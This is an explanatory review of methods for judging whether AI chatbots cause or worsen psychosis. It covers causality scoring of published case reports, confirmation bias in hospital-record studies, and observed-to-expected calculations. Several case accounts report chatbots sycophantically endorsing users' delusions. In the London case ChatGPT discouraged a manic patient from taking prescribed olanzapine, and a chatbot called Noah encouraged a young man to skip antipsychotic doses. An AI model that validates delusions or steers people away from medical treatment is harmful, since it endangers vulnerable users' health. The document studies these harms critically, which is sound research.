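A further problem with chatbots is that an alternative cause may itself result from using them. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who believed that unseen forces were targeting him over his freelance work with AI. He was using cannabis and anabolic steroids and had a history of drug-induced psychosis. He was also sleeping very little because he worked ever longer hours with AI. The lost sleep may therefore have been a step between the AI and the illness, yet a rater who listed it as an alternative cause would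 take a point off the AI's score. A better form would ask why the person was not sleeping. The man left the emergency department the next day and declined treatment, so nobody could observe what happened when he stopped using AI.

The questions on placebo and blood levels have no real equivalent for chatbots, because no conversation is inert and no number of messages is toxic in itself. Without them, the highest possible total is 11, or 8 if there is no usable evidence from stopping or restarting use. Most chatbot cases could therefore never be rated "definite", however strong the other evidence.

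A rater could instead ask questions about the chat log, such as when the person first states the belief and when the chatbot first agrees with it. If the person was already certain, the chatbot probably did not create the belief, though it may have strengthened it. The chatbot is more likely to have contributed if it suggested the idea, or if the person had doubts that faded as it repeatedly agreed. The log can also show whether the chatbot ever disagreed and what the person did next, and the times of the messages can suggest nights without sleep. Nobody has tested such questions as part of a causality scale.

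Raters would need a clear definition of what counts as a chatbot validating someone's beliefs. In a study by Morrin and colleagues, pairs of raters judged this from descriptions written by users and relatives, and agreed on 73.5% of accounts (kappa 0.52). Raters in *The Dynamics of Delusion* had the chatbots' actual messages, but their agreement was only slightly higher.

### The UCSF case, question by question

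The case of the 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother is a good test because her doctors had her medical history and her chat logs. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the case, which came from the University of California, San Francisco. The woman worked in medicine and had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, and had never been psychotic or manic before.

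She first used ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o at the time, after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it some mundane questions and others about an AI version of her brother, a software engineer, that she thought she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night she urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy" and "unlock" information about him. It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

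Her doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. The delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. She also went back to ChatGPT, which had moved to GPT-5. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

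The table shows how two raters could score the first episode in Pierre and colleagues' report on the Naranjo scale, using the later relapse as evidence on rechallenge. Pierre and colleagues did not publish a Naranjo score.

| Question | Cautious rater | Generous rater | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | +1 | By late 2026 there are several detailed reports, but none is conclusive about cause |
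| 2. Timing | 0 | +2 | She was ill after using ChatGPT, but her search for something she was "supposed to find" may already have been a symptom |
| 3. Stopping | 0 | +1 | She improved away from ChatGPT, but on antipsychotics and without the stimulant |
| 4. Restarting | 0 | +2 | She relapsed after resuming ChatGPT, but also after resuming the stimulant, stopping the antipsychotic and losing sleep |
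| 5. Other causes | −1 | 0 | Sleep loss or the stimulant could explain the episode, or the investigation was incomplete |
| 6 to 9. Placebo, blood level, dose, earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | Psychiatrists observed the psychosis |
| Total | 0 (doubtful) | 7 (probable) | |

Two points on question 5 would raise the total to 9, or "definite". A rater might give them by treating her sleep loss and medication as mere susceptibilities, which LiverTox does not count as alternative causes. That would be too generous, because the rules require a systematic evaluation that has excluded other causes, and her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder when they discharged her.

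The evidence best supports a total score of 2 or 3. The case gets two points for timing, since nothing in the report shows that the patient had a fixed delusion before she opened ChatGPT, and one for the psychiatrists' observations. It loses one for other possible causes and may gain one for earlier reports. Either total rates the chatbot's contribution as "possible", and a plain reading of the WHO-UMC criteria gives the same rating.

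The relapse should not be given the two points for a positive rechallenge. She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. If the chatbot's agreement caused the harm, she was exposed to much less of it the second time. But she was again taking the stimulant and sleeping little. The relapse therefore supports those explanations at least as well as it supports ChatGPT as the cause.

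Methylphenidate, scored for comparison, gets 3. It earns the point for earlier reports because psychosis is a recognised side effect of stimulants, and the other answers are the same as for ChatGPT. LiverTox's rules are to score each suspect separately and treat the highest scorer as the cause, so methylphenidate would rank at least as high as ChatGPT. But the questionnaire ignores how long she had been on the drug before she fell ill. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* also criticises it for assessing one drug at a time and ignoring interactions. Lack of sleep, a stimulant and an agreeable chatbot may have caused her psychosis only in combination, and the questionnaire cannot record that.

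### The London case and the need for two ratings

In the London case, the chatbot's role in starting the illness looks weaker, but its interference with treatment is better documented. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event, he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, a liquid form of the drug, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week, he slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He talked at length to ChatGPT, again using GPT-4o, to make sense of the experience.

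He later gave his doctors the full transcript of one conversation, which began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly endorsed his grandiose ideas and suggested ways to promote them. When he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, which the hospital had just prescribed. He refused it and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan on the ward included the words "no ChatGPT".

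This case needs separate causality ratings for the start of the patient's illness and for his refusal of olanzapine. According to the case report, the drugs are the more likely cause of the illness, and "unlikely" is a fair rating for whether ChatGPT started it. "Probable" would be fair for the refusal, since ChatGPT's advice against the medication is in the log and the patient himself mentioned it. A regulator who saw only the "unlikely" rating might discard the case and miss the chatbot's advice to a manic patient, while one who saw only "probable" might conclude that ChatGPT had caused his mania.

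Whether ChatGPT prolonged the illness is a separate question, and the evidence supports an answer no stronger than "possible". The man accepted olanzapine once he was admitted, so the delay in treatment was probably short. He might have refused the first dose anyway, since he refused another sedative on the ward, where he was not supposed to use ChatGPT, and later stopped olanzapine during a stay in a private hospital. He also kept improving after he stopped the drug.

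Psychiatrists already distinguish these effects when they discuss cases. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González reports that Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF doctors, sees three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, it may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become more severe. A form with separate ratings for onset and worsening would let a rater record the last possibility without claiming that the chatbot caused the illness.

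A chatbot may contribute to a person's illness even if the illness began before the heavy use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media when he entered treatment. He later began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him cut down on the chatbot, and his delusions weakened over about three months. Noah did not start his illness but may well have prolonged it. His improvement after the switch supports this view, because the injections removed the daily decision about whether to take his medication, which Noah had been influencing. But because he cut down on Noah at the same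 time, his improvement cannot show how much harm the conversations did apart from the missed doses.

Judging whether a chatbot worsened an illness takes different evidence from judging whether it triggered one. The rater needs to know how ill the person was before the heavy use, how ill they were afterwards, and how such an illness usually develops without a chatbot. Early psychosis often gets worse before anyone treats it, so a decline during heavy use is by itself weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. The evidence is stronger if the person did something specific after the chatbot advised it, such as skipping a dose.

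Judgements about single cases already affect published figures. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, raters decided that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of 28 patients and set off new symptoms in 3. They agreed on 83.3% of the patients, using a rating system that the study describes as not clinically validated. Different decisions about three patients could have doubled the number with new symptoms attributed to chatbots, or reduced it to zero.

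### What a chat log can prove

A complete log can settle disputes that often can't be settled in a drug case. The London man's transcript shows that ChatGPT advised him against olanzapine, so nobody has to rely on his memory. A log can also correct a one-sided story. The UCSF woman's log contains the chatbot's warnings as well as its encouragement, and it shows that she pressed it to answer in a magical style. The London transcript contains no such request, although the man may have made one in a conversation his doctors did not have a record of.

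Clinicians should therefore ask early for every conversation from the relevant period, including those with other chatbots. The 19-year-old's safety plan included deleting his chat history, which may have helped him but would also destroy the best evidence of what Noah had told him. Saving a copy first, with his consent, would have preserved that evidence. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that clinicians go through excerpts with the patient, who can explain which messages were jokes and which mattered.

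Even a complete chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A few hours before her admission, the woman in the UCSF case read the chatbot's reply that she was not crazy. By then she had lost a lot of sleep, was taking a stimulant and was grieving for her brother. Without the chatbot, she might have spent the night searching his old social media accounts and still been admitted, or she might have gone to bed and avoided admission that night.

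Feeding the same messages to another chatbot can help test whether a safer reply was possible. The London man tried this after he recovered, and the other chatbot suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is some evidence that ChatGPT could have replied more safely, but it cannot show that he would have taken the advice, since by his own account he was ignoring his family, friends and doctors at the time.

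Comparing many patients could narrow the uncertainty. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. If people whose chatbots challenged them recovered sooner than similar people whose chatbots agreed with them, that would be some evidence of the likely effect of agreement. That effect would still be an average, and any one patient might have done better or worse.

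### No validated scale for chatbot harm

Nobody appears to have published a causality scale for chatbot harm by early December 2026. The classification proposed in *Digital Adverse Events* does not include a way to grade how likely a causal link is.

Psychotherapy may be a closer model than drugs, because the exposure is also a conversation. The UE-ATR, a checklist for therapists, lists 16 unwanted events, such as new symptoms, and has a five-point scale from "unrelated" to "related" to the treatment. In *Evaluating the UE‐ATR Checklist*, Houben, Backus and colleagues (2025) tested whether the checklist made people consider more causes. They gave 104 clinicians and psychology students an invented case of disappointing therapy, with or without the checklist, and asked them to divide 100 points among five possible causes.

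The researchers then squared each cause's share and added the results to get an index. The index is 1 when a participant blames a single cause and 0.2 when they divide the points equally among five. The average was 0.362 with the checklist and 0.363 without it, but most users thought the checklist was useful. The test was limited because nobody verified that participants had used the checklist properly, and both groups were already considering several causes. Still, clinicians' approval of a new chatbot scale would be poor evidence that it improved their judgement.

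Trials of digital treatments also rely on untested judgements of cause. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* (Allan, Ward and colleagues, 2024) collected 593 reports of adverse events from 18 evaluations of apps, virtual reality and similar tools. The trial teams classed only 29 (4.9%) as related to the treatment or to trial procedures. This low share is reassuring only if the teams judged correctly, and 27% of the studies gave no judgement of cause for at least some events. The 593 reports also include some from people in comparison groups.

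A new scale would need testing on cases where the chatbot probably didn't contribute, as well as on suspected harms. Testing could start with the 17 patients with psychosis in the medical-records study whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. If raters often scored the link as "probable" in patients like these, the scale would produce too many false positives to use on other patients.

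## Limiting clinicians' confirmation bias when cases are found in medical records

Many of the better-documented cases come from hospital notes. A chatbot appears in a note only if a clinician asked or heard about it and thought it worth writing down. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and believe evidence that fits one's expectations, can affect each step.

Many clinicians now expect chatbots to do harm. The American Psychological Association surveyed US psychologists in April 2026. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, 97% agreed that chatbots might inadvertently reinforce delusional beliefs or negative behaviour, and 15% reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions related to chatbot use. Clinicians may be right about the danger, but their expectations can still distort the case count if they question some patients more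 closely than others as a result.

### From the question to the rating

Clinicians' expectations first affect which patients they ask about chatbot use. A psychiatrist who admits a young man convinced that he is a prophet may ask him about ChatGPT because she has read about such cases. Her next patient has panic attacks, so she asks about caffeine instead. If both patients talk to a chatbot every night, she will record it only for the young man.

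Patients seldom volunteer that they have used a chatbot. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

Expectation also affects what the clinician writes down. The psychiatrist may write a paragraph about the young man's chatbot use but omit the other patient's because it seems irrelevant to panic attacks. Her wording can also turn a habit ("uses ChatGPT most evenings") into a conclusion about cause ("delusions reinforced by ChatGPT"). *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it. A clinician who writes "reinforced" about such a patient is guessing.

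Confirmation bias can also enter when a researcher rates a clinical note months after it was written. A note such as "Discusses his theory with ChatGPT every night" could describe a cause of the illness, a symptom of it or a harmless habit. A researcher who knows that the study is about harm is more likely to read it as a cause.

### How unequal questioning creates a false link

In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with psychosis and 1,000 with other conditions. In each group, 30% use chatbots heavily, so heavy use and psychosis are not linked. Clinicians ask 60% of the patients with psychosis about chatbots and 10% of the others. They choose whom to ask without knowing who the heavy users are, and every heavy user they ask answers truthfully.

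| | Psychosis | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heavy users | 300 | 300 |
| Heavy users on record | 180 | 30 |
| Patients with no heavy use on record | 820 | 970 |

A researcher who treats silence in the notes as non-use would calculate an odds ratio of

(180 × 970) / (820 × 30) = 7.1

The true value is 1, but the 95% interval of 4.8 to 10.6 makes the wrong result look secure. The error comes from counting 390 heavy users as non-users because nobody asked them about their use. Adding more patients would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

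Selective note-taking makes this bias worse. If clinicians record 90% of the "yes" answers about chatbot use from psychotic patients but only half of those from other patients, the records will list 162 users among the psychotic patients and 15 among the others, and the odds ratio will rise to 12.7.

The first error disappears if clinicians also record whom they asked and who said no. Of the 600 psychotic patients they asked, 180 were heavy users, as were 30 of the 100 other patients they asked. Both shares are 30%, which gives the correct odds ratio of 1. This works only because the clinicians in the example chose patients regardless of their likely chatbot use. Real clinicians might ask mainly young people or those who arrive holding a phone.

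### The Danish records: 38 patients

Researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of a regional psychiatric service that covers about 1.4 million people. Between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, the service saw 53,974 patients and its staff wrote 10.7 million notes. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each that ChatGPT had supplied at their request. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, or about one patient in 430.

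Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged the notes on 38 patients to be compatible with harm. Delusions were the main problem for 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Mania, compulsions, depression, anxiety and several other categories each had fewer than five patients, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers or describing the cases.

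A note met the criterion if chatbot use "potentially contributes" to mental illness. The instructions listed examples such as stimulating delusions or mania, being the object of a delusion, and answering questions about suicide methods. This criterion is broad enough to include a suicidal patient who asks a chatbot about methods, even if the suicidal thoughts came first and a search engine would have given the same answer. A broad criterion suits an initial search, which should miss as few cases as possible, but it establishes only that a chatbot may have harmed the 38 patients.

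The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Aarhus University's announcement, *New research*, gives the figure of 38 but not the number of patients who may have benefited.

The researchers warned against using the study's figures to estimate how often such harm occurs, for three reasons. Nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot, staff did not question patients systematically, and the search terms were narrow, with ChatGPT the only product name.

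Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who leads the group, suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had since received many messages from users and relatives that supported his concern. He told the university that the new findings support the group's hypothesis. Two colleagues rated the notes instead of Østergaard, which partly guards against bias, but the definition of harm they used closely matched the hypothesis.

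### The Vanderbilt records: 28 patients

The American records study, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there searched the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. So they were looking for something they already believed was increasing.

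The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a search of the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and discarded records without a primary diagnosis of psychosis, which left 73 patients. Three raters read these patients' notes and classed 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots in a neutral way.

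*Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a report in a Russian science magazine, gives the fullest comparison of the three groups.

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, no documented use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The differences between the first group and the other two were statistically significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.006). Patients with AI psychosis were also younger and more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

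Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" and turn to chatbots to make sense of their experience. Unequal questioning could produce a similar pattern. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors usually search for a cause and ask the family about drugs, sleep and recent changes. They may ask much less at a patient's tenth admission. A reviewer may also find it easier to blame a chatbot when no long history of illness explains the symptoms. Comparing the three groups removes some of this bias, since every patient had psychosis and a mention of AI in the notes, but a detailed history is more likely to reveal harm than a short mention.

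The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), as the object of the delusion in six, and as a catalyst in three. Лищук counts the remaining patient as a co-author case, but 刘's Chinese news report *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (2026) places that patient outside all four categories. The study is limited by its unvalidated rating system and its use of a single hospital.

The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the 215,712 people in the search. This percentage cannot be used as the risk of AI psychosis among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of those people used a chatbot or how many were asked about it by a clinician. The study also cannot show whether psychotic patients use chatbots more than other patients do, because it excluded everyone without psychosis.

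The number may also depend heavily on a few attentive clinicians. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. If all seven are among the 28, that psychologist's patients make up a quarter of the total.

### Did cases rise because of GPT-4o?

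Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers noted that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so 16 of the 28 cases would fall there if cases were spread evenly. By chance alone, 24 or more would fall there only about once in 800 times.

Even if the risk per user stayed the same, though, we would not expect cases to be spread evenly, because ChatGPT launched the day before the study period began and its use then grew enormously. McBain and colleagues found that the share of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, although the question's wording changed slightly. The table shows how many cases would fall after the release under three simple assumptions, each with a constant risk per user.

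| Assumption | Share after release | Expected cases out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Use and recording stay constant | 57% | 16 |
| Use grows in a straight line from zero | 82% | 23 |
| Use and the chance that a clinician records it both grow this way | 92% | 26 |

The observed number, 24, lies between the last two. Growth in use and awareness could therefore explain the timing even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than earlier models. The real growth was not linear, and the calculation does not rule out that GPT-4o was more dangerous, but it means that the 24 cases are very weak evidence that it was.

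The notes are also a poor guide to which model people used. "ChatGPT" was the matching search term for only 15 of the 28 patients, and some of the others may have used a different product. The dates for the 17 patients with neutral use would make a better comparison. If about 86% of those were also after May 2024, the likely cause would be more patients using chatbots and more clinicians recording it.

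### Asking every patient the same questions

A hospital can remove much of the bias by asking every patient the same questions. For six months from October 2025, Diel, Weber and colleagues gave new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic a questionnaire before a clinician assessed them (*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 2026). Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health at least once.

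Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had any mention of a chatbot in their records. The German figure is about 130 times higher. The two are not directly comparable, because the German patients were studied later, most of them had depression, and the question covered their whole lives. But those differences probably explain only a small part of the gap, so most Danish patients who used chatbots must have had no mention of it in their notes.

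The German clinic also shows how to record chatbot use before diagnosis. Patients answered without knowing what a psychiatrist would conclude, and no clinician chose whom to ask. However, 236 of the 1,048 patients left the main question blank, and only five of those who answered it had a psychotic disorder, so the results provide almost no information about psychosis. Someone in an acute episode may be unable to fill in a form, so staff could ask a relative, repeat the questions when the patient has improved, and record who answered and when.

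Patients may not answer identical questions with equal accuracy. A patient looking for the cause of a breakdown may remember more late-night chatbot conversations than a patient with a phobia would. Chat logs avoid this problem if patients share them, because they predate the diagnosis.

Some current advice would lead clinicians to question all patients about AI use. *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a *JAMA Psychiatry* article that urges therapists to ask about AI as regularly as they ask about sleep, exercise and drinking. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers structured questions on what people use AI for, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their beliefs, safety and daily life. But it recommends that the depth of questioning be guided by clinical relevance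 and available time "rather than applied uniformly to every patient". That is reasonable in a busy clinic, and the framework is not meant as a screening tool, but in surveillance it would recreate the unequal questioning in the invented example. A hospital could ask everyone three or four fixed questions and keep the longer interview for patients who need it.

Sheffield now recommends that psychiatrists assess patients' AI use and check in about it regularly. If Vanderbilt's clinicians follow that advice, the hospital's records will contain more cases in 2027 even if no more patients are harmed. Researchers who later study those records will need to know when clinicians began asking about AI use.

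### Blinding the reviewers and planting decoys

Drug trials often hide from assessors which patients received the drug, so that hopes and fears about it do not influence the scores. Reviewers of medical notes could do something similar. One person would remove every reference to chatbots, and another would use the edited notes to date the first symptoms and rate their severity. A third would read only the passages about chatbot use and record its dates, length and content. The team would combine the two sets of findings only after both were final.

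Hiding chatbot use from the clinicians who review records is harder when the delusion is about the chatbot, because deleting mentions of the chatbot also deletes the symptom. The person redacting the record could replace "ChatGPT" with a neutral phrase such as "an outside source", which would let the reviewer judge how firmly the patient held the belief. The last step cannot be blinded, because anyone who decides whether a chatbot amplified an illness has to see both the conversation and the symptoms.

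Investigators can measure reviewers' confirmation bias by secretly mixing decoys in with the real notes. A decoy is a realistic note in which the chatbot did no harm. Some decoys could describe patients who used a chatbot for recipes. Others could be notes about a friend or an online forum, with a chatbot substituted. If reviewers blame the chatbot more often than the friend in otherwise identical notes, their expectations are influencing the ratings.

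The results can also correct the count. For example, reviewers might find harm in 40 of 100 real notes and in 10 of 50 decoys, a false-positive rate of 20%. If they make the same mistake in real notes and miss no true cases, the number of true cases x satisfies

x + 0.2 × (100 − x) = 40

which gives x = 25. The reviewers would have overstated the number of harmed patients by 60%.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* used controls and blinding on a related problem. Clinicians blindly rated ChatGPT's replies to psychotic prompts and ordinary control prompts. Diel and colleagues partly blinded their study too. The two people who sorted patients' written comments did not know the patients' diagnoses or other answers, and they later reached a kappa of 0.67 for agreement on a sample of the comments. These studies show that blinding is practical in psychiatric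 research on chatbots, but neither measured how much bias it removed.

There is better evidence for decoys from drug safety. Schuemie and colleagues' vaccine study used control outcomes on the same principle, and correcting for the bias they revealed removed most of the remaining false alarms. A more structured form may achieve less, since the checklist that Houben and colleagues tested made almost no difference. No study appears to have tested blinding or decoys on clinical notes about chatbots.

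### Counting benefits and fixing the criteria

Reviewers who look only for harm will miss any benefits. All four of Vanderbilt's categories describe ways a chatbot can be involved in psychosis, and the closest to a good outcome was "neutral use". It would be fairer for reviewers to rate possible benefit and possible harm separately, by the same standard of evidence. If they record harm when a chatbot "potentially contributes" to illness, they should also record benefit when it "potentially contributes" to recovery. Both can apply to one patient, for instance if a chatbot persuades her to see a doctor and later agrees with her delusion that the doctor is spying on her.

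Questions to patients should also be balanced. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) reports advice to ask what people found helpful and what they found unhelpful or problematic. The German questionnaire did this for personal crises. Of 121 patients who had turned to a chatbot in one, 82 found it unhelpful and 39 found it helpful. Asking only about bad experiences would have missed the 39. The overall rating averaged 59 out of 100, so asking only for that would have missed that most of these patients found the chatbot unhelpful in a crisis.

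Researchers should also fix the search terms, definitions and rating rules before they read any notes. Otherwise they may widen a definition when an interesting case almost fits. Vanderbilt's researchers did well to choose their four categories in advance, but people can still interpret a category differently. In the Harvard Gazette, John Torous, who helped devise the four categories, restricts "amplifier" to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Only 11 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients were not in their first episode, so at least 7 of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. By Torous's definition, those patients might belong in another category. Publishing the rules with worked examples before the search would let other hospitals count cases in the same way.

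### A larger problem or a rare event

Østergaard accepts that part of the increase in notes probably reflects greater awareness among staff, but he welcomes that awareness because he thinks the Danish cases found so far are only a small fraction of the total. The evidence on disclosure supports him, since most young people who consult chatbots about their mental health tell nobody. People who never see a psychiatrist also cannot appear in psychiatric records.

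However, the patients clinicians don't ask about chatbots are probably less likely to have been harmed by them, because clinicians are most likely to ask when the symptoms resemble the published cases. If Vanderbilt's clinicians had asked only one psychotic patient in ten, and the rest had been just as likely to be harmed, the true number of harmed patients would be about 280. Selective questioning would make it lower. Even 280 would be only one in 770 of the patients in the search, though a larger share of those with psychosis.

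Torous, by contrast, told the Harvard Gazette that psychiatrists are not seeing people come to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. On this view, the cases in the records are rare, and their apparent pattern depends on which patients clinicians asked. But confirmation bias could also make cases seem rarer than they are. A person who believes that a chatbot has revealed a divine mission is unlikely to blame it for an illness, and a psychiatrist who thinks such cases are very rare has little reason to ask.

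Both readings can be partly true, because the records may miss many harmed patients and also exaggerate the chatbot's role in the patients they include. The low percentages in the two studies cannot show which reading is closer to the truth, because they depend on how often clinicians asked about chatbot use.

A hospital could learn more by asking every patient the same questions for a year and having partly blinded reviewers rate the answers alongside decoys. If the number of known chatbot users rose sharply but the number of patients rated as harmed barely changed, that would support Torous's reading. If both numbers rose sharply and the reviewers seldom found harm in the decoys, that would support Østergaard's.

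## Comparing reported cases with the number expected by coincidence

Some chatbot users would become psychotic in any given month even if chatbots were harmless, just as some people fall ill soon after a vaccination for unrelated reasons. In an observed-to-expected analysis, vaccine-safety staff estimate how many such coincidences to expect and compare that number with the number of cases reported to them.

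### The calculation for a vaccine

Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, describe three components of the expected number. Analysts need to know how many people had the vaccine, how long after a dose it could plausibly cause the illness (the risk window), and how often the illness occurs without the vaccine (the background rate). They multiply the three:

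expected cases = people exposed × time at risk × background rate

In this invented example, 10 million people receive one dose, the risk window is 21 days, and the illness normally affects 2 people per 100,000 a year. The total time at risk is 10 million × 21/365, or about 575,000 person-years, so analysts would expect 11.5 cases by coincidence. If 30 cases are reported, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 2.6, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 3.7. Under the rule in *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination, Germany*, this is a signal because the lower limit is above 1.

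The inputs are often rough even for vaccines. *Global Safety Assessment of Adverse Events of Special Interest*, a study of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, had to assume that people received 58% of the doses distributed.

The method also has a poor record of finding new problems. European regulators required manufacturers to use it for dozens of conditions after Covid-19 vaccination, and some manufacturers were calculating more than 600 ratios by late 2023. Serradell and colleagues report that none of the high ratios led to a confirmed harm. The first analyses of myocarditis showed no excess. Israel's health ministry noticed cases in young men, and the excess appeared only when analysts split the data by age and sex. Serradell and her co-authors work for vaccine manufacturers, which would like to do fewer of these calculations, but the myocarditis example does show that totals can hide an excess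 in one group.

### About 240,000 cases a year by coincidence

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). For the background rate, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled 44 estimates for people aged 18 to 64. They found 26.6 first episodes of psychotic disorder per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% interval from 22.0 to 31.7. If 900 million people use ChatGPT all year and have this average risk, the expected number of new cases is

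900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 239,400

The interval around the background rate gives a range of 198,000 to 285,000 expected cases. Rates in individual places vary far more, from 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study. Applied to all ChatGPT users, those two rates would give 57,000 and 810,000 cases. Of the 177 publications in the review, 79% came from Europe, while people use ChatGPT worldwide.

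Incidence varies with age nearly as much as with place. One multinational study in the review found 44.2 first episodes per 100,000 person-years at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. A chatbot popular with students would have up to eight times as many coincidental cases per user as one popular with people in their early sixties. Young adults also seem especially likely to confide in chatbots. Gavin, in *AI and psychosis*, cites a survey in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used AI for mental-health advice, compared with 13% of those aged 12 to 21.

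The background rate predates ChatGPT, so no chatbot can have affected it, but it may be out of date. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish vaccine study, compared rates from three periods because the pandemic might have changed them.

The observed cases must also be of the same illness that the background rate covers. Jongsma and colleagues counted first episodes of psychosis and kept substance-induced psychosis separate. A matching count of chatbot cases would leave out relapses, mania without psychosis, and drug-induced cases such as the London man's. AI-associated psychosis has no background rate, since nobody can have it without using AI. Analysts would therefore have to count all first episodes of psychosis among users, including those in which the chatbot seems to have played no part.

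The risk window is harder to choose for a chatbot than for a vaccine, because people use chatbots continually. About 1,460 of the roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have had a first psychotic episode anyway in the four days before OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update. A four-week window, which allows for illness that takes time to develop, raises the number to about 10,200.

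### What a 1% increase would look like

If ChatGPT raised the rate of new psychotic disorders by 1%, it would cause about 2,400 extra cases a year. The yearly total would typically vary by chance by about 500 cases, the square root of the expected 239,400, so analysts could detect the increase if they counted every case and knew the background rate exactly. But nobody knows that rate to within 1%. Estimates of the expected number range from 198,000 to 285,000, and even a 19% increase from 239,400 would leave the total inside that range.

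Case stories therefore can't show that there are more cases than coincidence would produce. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people who fall ill by coincidence had spent weeks discussing a delusion with ChatGPT, and it had agreed with them. There would be about 240 cases a year with transcripts as alarming as the published ones, even if all of these people would have become ill without ChatGPT.

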